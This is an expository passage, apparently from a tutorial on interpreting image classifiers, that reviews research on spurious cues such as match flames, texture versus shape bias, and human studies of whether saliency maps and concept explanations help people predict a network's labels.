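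This survey also screened every ImageNet class, and its 100 test classes include lighter. A harmful cue for lighters would be a good reason to test matches, but not a substitute for testing them. The two surveys often disagree. *Salient ImageNet* had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes, including dumbbell, so a class that passes one survey may still have a shortcut.

A classifier may be especially likely to rely on a shortcut when the object is small. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) studied 15 classes with very strong spurious cues and found that the objects were less centred and filled much less of the photograph than those in an easier collection. Matches may pose the same problem, because a match is thin and often fills little of the picture, while its flame is bright and easy to detect.

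### Texture against shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks generally rely on shape or texture by making images in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% of people's matched the shape, compared with about 22% of an ordinary ResNet-50's. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. Training a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs, where texture no longer revealed the class, raised its share of shape answers to about 81%.

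Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this design. The supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. The texture covers the background as well as the object, so the network receives more evidence for the texture class. The human participants answered by clicking on icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

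Their own experiment weakened one cue at a time. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog and airplane. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted the shapes of the parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by making the photographs grey. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose a category from a list of words. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and the networks kept.

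| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that newer training greatly reduces this dependence.

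Images with conflicting cues show which cue determines the label when the two disagree, while weakening a cue shows whether the network can still classify the image with less of it. Suppose a network adds 3 to a class score for the right texture and 2 for the right shape. On a cat with elephant skin, elephant scores 3 and cat scores 2, so the label follows the texture, as it would in every such conflict. If someone removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, cat still scores 2 and elephant scores 0, so the label doesn't change. The test with conflicting cues would therefore rate this network as completely biased towards texture, even though the other test would show that it can classify ordinary photographs without texture.

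The newer experiment also didn't weaken the cues equally. The researchers measured how much shape and texture remained after similar edits to 800 ImageNet photographs. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. The larger drop for local shape may therefore partly reflect a stronger edit. A stronger blur would remove more texture but also damage the shape. The results are good evidence that ResNet-50 needs local shape, but weaker evidence that it hardly needs texture.

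Texture and colour can each be a legitimate cue or a shortcut, depending on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour than networks trained on ordinary photographs, which makes sense because doctors also use colour in diagnosis. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which helps to identify fields and residential areas.

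An average over many classes is also weak evidence about matches. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture, but corn, zebra and stone wall were among the exceptions. A flame has no fixed outline, so a network that uses it may well rely on colour or brightness. If turning the paired photographs grey removes most of the lit matches' advantage, the network was probably using the colour of the flame.

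### Reducing the influence of the flame

If the flame is a shortcut given the classifier's intended use, one remedy is to retrain the last layer of the network on photographs without it. Moayeri and colleagues did this for 357 classes, using the 100 training photographs from each class that had the weakest spurious cues. The gap in accuracy between photographs with strong and weak cues fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

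Neuhaus and colleagues offer a correction that needs no retraining, called SpuFix. It subtracts whatever the spurious components add to the class score:

$$S_c^{\text{fix}}(x) = S_c(x) - \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{spurious}} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

To check it, they collected ten photographs of American flags without poles, and did not use any network to choose them. Their original network labelled seven of the ten "flagpole", and the corrected one labelled none that way. For bird feeders without hummingbirds, the number of wrong labels fell only from six to three.

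Training on a longer list of classes also helps. A ConvNeXt trained only on the usual 1,000 classes had an average AUC of 0.80 on the 100 test classes. The same design scored 0.91 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, whose much longer list has separate classes for flags and flagpoles. A separate class for flames might similarly teach a network that a flame doesn't have to mean a match.

Removing a cue can also make a classifier worse. In the invented model from earlier, a burning match scores 7 for matchstick, 5 for candle and 4 for nail. The flame supplies 4 of the 7 matchstick points, so removing that cue lowers the score to 3 and changes the label to "candle". The corrected model would no longer mistake a flame for a match, but it would also stop recognising lit matches and still label unlit ones "nail". Retraining the last layer can avoid this only if the network already has a detector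 for a feature more specific to matches, such as the match head. If it doesn't, the earlier layers need training too, on photographs that include unlit matches, candles and nails.

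## Finding out whether people read the explanation correctly

A heatmap can be faithful and still leave a person with a false belief about the network. Suppose a network recognises matches by a small bright spot on a dark background. A faithful heatmap of a burning match marks the tip. Most viewers would see fire there and conclude that the network detects fire, although the map shows only which part of the image the network used. They would then wrongly expect it to recognise a match burning in sunlight, and it might well surprise them by labelling a small lamp in a dark room "matchstick".

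### Predicting the network's labels

The standard test checks for mistaken expectations like these. People study photographs along with the network's labels and an explanation of each label, then predict how the network will label new photographs. Researchers call this ability simulatability, or forward simulation. A prediction is correct if it matches the network's output, even when the network is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifiers, scores these predictions separately from naming the bird, because someone can identify the bird and still fail to predict the network's mistake.

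Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned the test into a score. Let $f(x)$ be the network's label for photograph $x$, $\psi_E(x)$ the prediction of a person who trained with explanations, and $\psi_0(x)$ the prediction of a person who trained on the same photographs without them. Then

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P\bigl(\psi_E(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi_0(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

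If people predict 60% of labels correctly without heatmaps and 75% with them (invented figures), the utility is 1.25. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

Participants must not see the explanations during the test, because the explanations could give the answer away. For example, a method that coloured the top half of every match photograph and the bottom half of every candle photograph would let people predict the network's answers perfectly without learning anything about the network. If participants already know the objects, half the test photographs should also be ones the network gets wrong, so that someone who just names the object scores 50%.

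### Modest gains from heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs: six in which the network had correctly detected the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had detected an animal that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, and half, chosen independently of the first group, saw the network's scores.

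Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045), and showing the scores had no significant effect. Even 60.7% is hard to interpret as understanding, because a participant who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. The test contained no photographs in which the network had correctly found no animal, so the network had reported an animal in 10 of the 14 photographs.

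Colin's experiments were much larger, with three tasks and 1,150 participants recruited online. In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves mostly by the background. In the second, a network separated the leaves of two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. About 30 people took part in each condition of each task. They went through three rounds, each with five training and seven test photographs. One group saw maps unrelated to the network, showing what tends to catch the eye in a photograph.

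| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Sliding patch | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised the average score on huskies and wolves from 62% to 82%, and SmoothGrad and the sliding patch also helped significantly. On leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. Nothing helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude from the unrelated maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the last row supports this only weakly, since on leaves those maps did slightly better than no map.

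A heatmap works well for the huskies and wolves because the snow and the animal are in different parts of the photograph. The same is true of a match's flame and stick. A heatmap is less useful for telling whether the classifier recognises fire or brightness because, as in the fox example, both properties are in the same place.

### Deciding whether to accept a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, gave 320 lay people a different task, judging whether a ResNet-34's labels were right on either general ImageNet photographs or photographs of dogs. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The explanations included Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation, which searches for the region that best preserves the class score, and a map of the most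 noticeable object, made by a program that doesn't use the classifier. Another group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were closest to the test photograph, as measured by the network's features.

| What people saw | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
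| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest photographs helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM did. The Grad-CAM group did no better than the group whose maps were made without using the classifier, so they probably learned little about this particular network from the heatmaps.

On images of dogs, extremal perturbation and the nearest photographs both made people's decisions significantly worse. The heatmaps tended to mark a large part of the dog's body without indicating a feature that distinguishes the breed. The nearest photographs often showed a breed that lay people couldn't tell from the true one. With either kind of explanation, people tended to accept more wrong labels on images the researchers had altered to fool the network.

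The harm depends on how often the network is wrong. In this test it was wrong on two-thirds of the images, far more than in normal use. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the full set of unaltered dog photographs, people shown the nearest photographs made 82.9% correct decisions. A rule that accepted every label with at least 50% confidence made 81.1%. People shown heatmaps, or only confidence scores, did worse than the rule. Explanations that make people more willing to accept a label will look good wherever most labels are right.

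The researchers also tested 11 machine learning experts. The six who saw the nearest photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions. This kind of test measures how much an explanation helps people make a decision more than how well they understand the network, since a dog breeder could answer every question without understanding the network.

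### Heatmaps that are right by design

Poor results might simply mean that the heatmaps were wrong. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) looked for an upper limit on how much heatmaps could help people by using artificial "oracle" heatmaps that revealed the answer. The study asked 43 people with some machine learning experience to choose which of two train-and-bus detectors was more likely to be right about a photograph, and to predict whether blurring part of a photograph would change a detector's answer. In the first task, the difference between the two detectors' oracle maps always indicated the right choice.

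People who had the oracle maps throughout chose the better detector 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people with no maps. On the blurring task, the figures were 68.1% and 56.9%. Neither gain was statistically significant, but each of the seven groups had only about six people and the margins of error were around 10 points, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit.

Simple rules generated the oracle maps, yet one participant decided that a detector "looks for long horizontal smears". In the blurring task, when the detector had found no vehicle in a photograph, it usually still found none after blurring. Five-sixths of the people without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with only an eighth of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The maps may have drawn attention to details of single photographs and away from a pattern visible across all of them.

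*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the accuracy of the highlighting directly. It used line graphs instead of photographs so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about objects. A simulated AI assigned each graph to one of two classes depending on whether a particular stretch contained a peak or a valley. The highlighting either covered that whole stretch or was shifted partly off it. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, 200 people predicted the class of 20 more.

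| Overlap with the true stretch | Average correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell at 70% overlap, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, many people scored close to 50%. When Baer and colleagues asked the 51 people in that group what the AI was using, only 14 named the peaks and valleys, 31 named something else, such as a trend, and six gave no pattern. Most of them therefore named the wrong property even though the highlighting marked the right place. Unlabelled graphs are more abstract than photographs, so the proportions could differ for a picture of a match, but a viewer who sees the tip highlighted also has to guess which property of it the classifier is using.

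### Faithfulness scores and human results

Researchers still need most of these experiments because faithfulness scores are a poor guide to which heatmaps help people. Colin and colleagues compared utility with deletion scores and found a weak relationship in which methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, less useful. Some of the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. Integrated Gradients fits this pattern. Its scattered hot pixels scored well on deletion in the earlier comparison, but a person can't learn much from looking at them.

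Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found a similar mismatch in a study of 166 technology graduates. Each participant saw heatmaps from one method for 12 ImageNet classes, estimated how accurate a ResNet-50 was on each class, and judged which of six further photographs the model would label correctly.

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong judgements about single photographs | Best on how many of seven mathematical metrics |
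|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better estimates than the other two methods, although guided backpropagation scored best on most of the metrics. Participants' trust and satisfaction were about the same for all three, so a questionnaire about these would not have revealed the difference. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show that even Grad-CAM helped.

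Two of the metrics, deletion and the share of heat inside a box around the object, were each associated with better estimates for two of the three methods. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no relation between measures based on such boxes and correct decisions, with correlations from −0.12 to 0.22. Kares and colleagues may have found a relation because heat falls inside the box more often when the object is large and clear, and people may also find it easier to guess the network's accuracy on classes with such objects.

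### Concept explanations on the same test

Colin and colleagues suspected that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which part of the image the network uses, but not which feature of that part. Knowing that a network uses the ears doesn't help if the reader can't tell whether it uses their length, width or colour. To check this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in each pair of classes. The more alike the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the foxes' regions were the most alike. But the comparison covers only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways.

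CRAFT is a better test of this idea because Fel and colleagues designed it to show both where in the image the important features are and what the classifier recognises there. They ran the same three tasks with new participants.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, with a heatmap for each concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
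| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

On huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT predicted 94% of the labels, compared with 82% for people with Grad-CAM. On leaves, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heatmaps. All four researchers who designed the test also worked on CRAFT, and the heatmap scores come from the earlier experiment, so the groups weren't tested at the same time. The gain on huskies and wolves is still too large for either of these facts to explain easily.

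With the foxes, people who saw CRAFT's concepts were right 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no explanation. CRAFT should have helped if people's only problem was not knowing what the network had recognised. Its image crops may not solve that problem, because a crop of an ear doesn't show which property of the ear counts. It may also be that the network's mistakes on foxes follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 examples. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, and Fel and colleagues conclude only that the problem needs more work.

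Most recent studies of concept explanations do not measure prediction. In the ConEx study by Elisha and colleagues, participants matched a highlighted part of a photograph to one of five concepts, each shown through example images. The study compared concept methods only with one another. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people could correct the concepts a network had detected, and they made fewer corrections when they were also shown heatmaps. The paper takes this as a sign that the heatmaps gave enough insight, but people may also have checked less carefully.

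*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turned concepts into simple line drawings, which people interpreted faster than heatmaps. A separate process draws each sketch to fit the photograph, the concepts and the label, and the researchers describe the sketch as a rationalisation, not an account of how the network works internally. Reading a sketch faster doesn't help if it suggests a cue the network didn't use.

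Replacing participants with language models would make prediction tests cheaper. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which studies text classifiers, warns that a language model can make its predictions without using the explanations.

### Expectations and difficulty

Confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, probably accounts for some of the misreadings. In the test with cats and horses, participants assumed that the network would be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. On the cases it got wrong, they did worse than guessing. This was true across the groups as a whole, so the heatmaps can't be the main cause, but they didn't correct the problem either.

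The heatmaps did change which features people noticed. Parts and outlines that a heatmap can mark, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of the features people named with heatmaps and 54.6% without them. People with heatmaps mentioned colour and background less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that a heatmap can't easily show a general property such as contrast or lighting, and may lead people to overlook it. People could therefore easily misread a network that relied on how dark the whole photograph was.

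People can also misread concept explanations. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants a simulated AI's decisions about whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Five other images illustrated what the AI had treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was relying on the irrelevant background. Although an instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images, they rated the AI about equally whether the background stayed the same (55.0 out of 100) or varied (53.6). Only five participants clearly preferred it to vary.

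Müller and Klausing asked participants to rate the AI, not to say which features it used, so some may have noticed the background and thought it harmless. Even so, most people would probably see a set of crops that all show flames against a black background as a good flame concept, without asking whether the concept was darkness.

A test can hide the benefit of an explanation if it is too easy or too hard. In pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that people could easily predict the network's answer when its score was high, but hardly at all when the score was close to the threshold, so they used photographs with scores in between. An easy task also limits the utility score. People without explanations already predicted 75% of the leaf labels, so even perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.33. The maximum for huskies and wolves was 1.62, so a utility of 1.15 is a larger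 part of the possible gain on leaves.

### Reporting a finding about the match

It is easy to misread "The classifier looks at the flame" in nearly all of these ways. The sentence doesn't mention an alternative class, it names a property that the test may not have isolated, and it sounds as if it applied to every match. A report should include at least the following details.

| Detail | Example (invented results) | Misreading it prevents |
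|---|---|---|
| Contrast class | The burning tip favours "matchstick" over "nail", but not over "candle". | The tip is evidence for a match against every alternative. |
| Test used | Covering the tip changed the label to "nail". | The tip alone would be enough for the label. |
| Fills tried | This happened in 41 of 60 photographs with grey, 43 with strong blur and 42 with generated background. | The effect might come from a grey patch. |
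| Number of images | The 60 photographs show 12 different matches, all lit and all against dark backgrounds. | The result covers unlit matches or matches in daylight. |
| What was not tested | The tests did not separate fire from brightness or orange colour, and covered only one classifier. | The network has a concept of fire. |

The report should say "burning tip" until tests on photographs that separate fire from the things that usually appear with it support the word "flame". It should also give the result for a control area, such as "covering an equal area of background changed the label in 2 of 60 photographs". If the report includes a heatmap, the caption should name the method and its settings, and state that the colours show a location in the image, not which property the classifier recognises there. Including a few photographs that the classifier got wrong would help correct readers'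 assumption that it is usually right.

The writer can then run a small prediction test on the report. Someone who hasn't seen the results reads it and predicts the label for ten new photographs, including a match in sunlight, a blown-out match, a candle and a small lamp in the dark. The options should include "can't tell from the report", which is the right answer for the match in sunlight and the lamp. If a reader confidently predicts "matchstick" for the match in sunlight, they have read the report as being about fire, and the writer should revise it.
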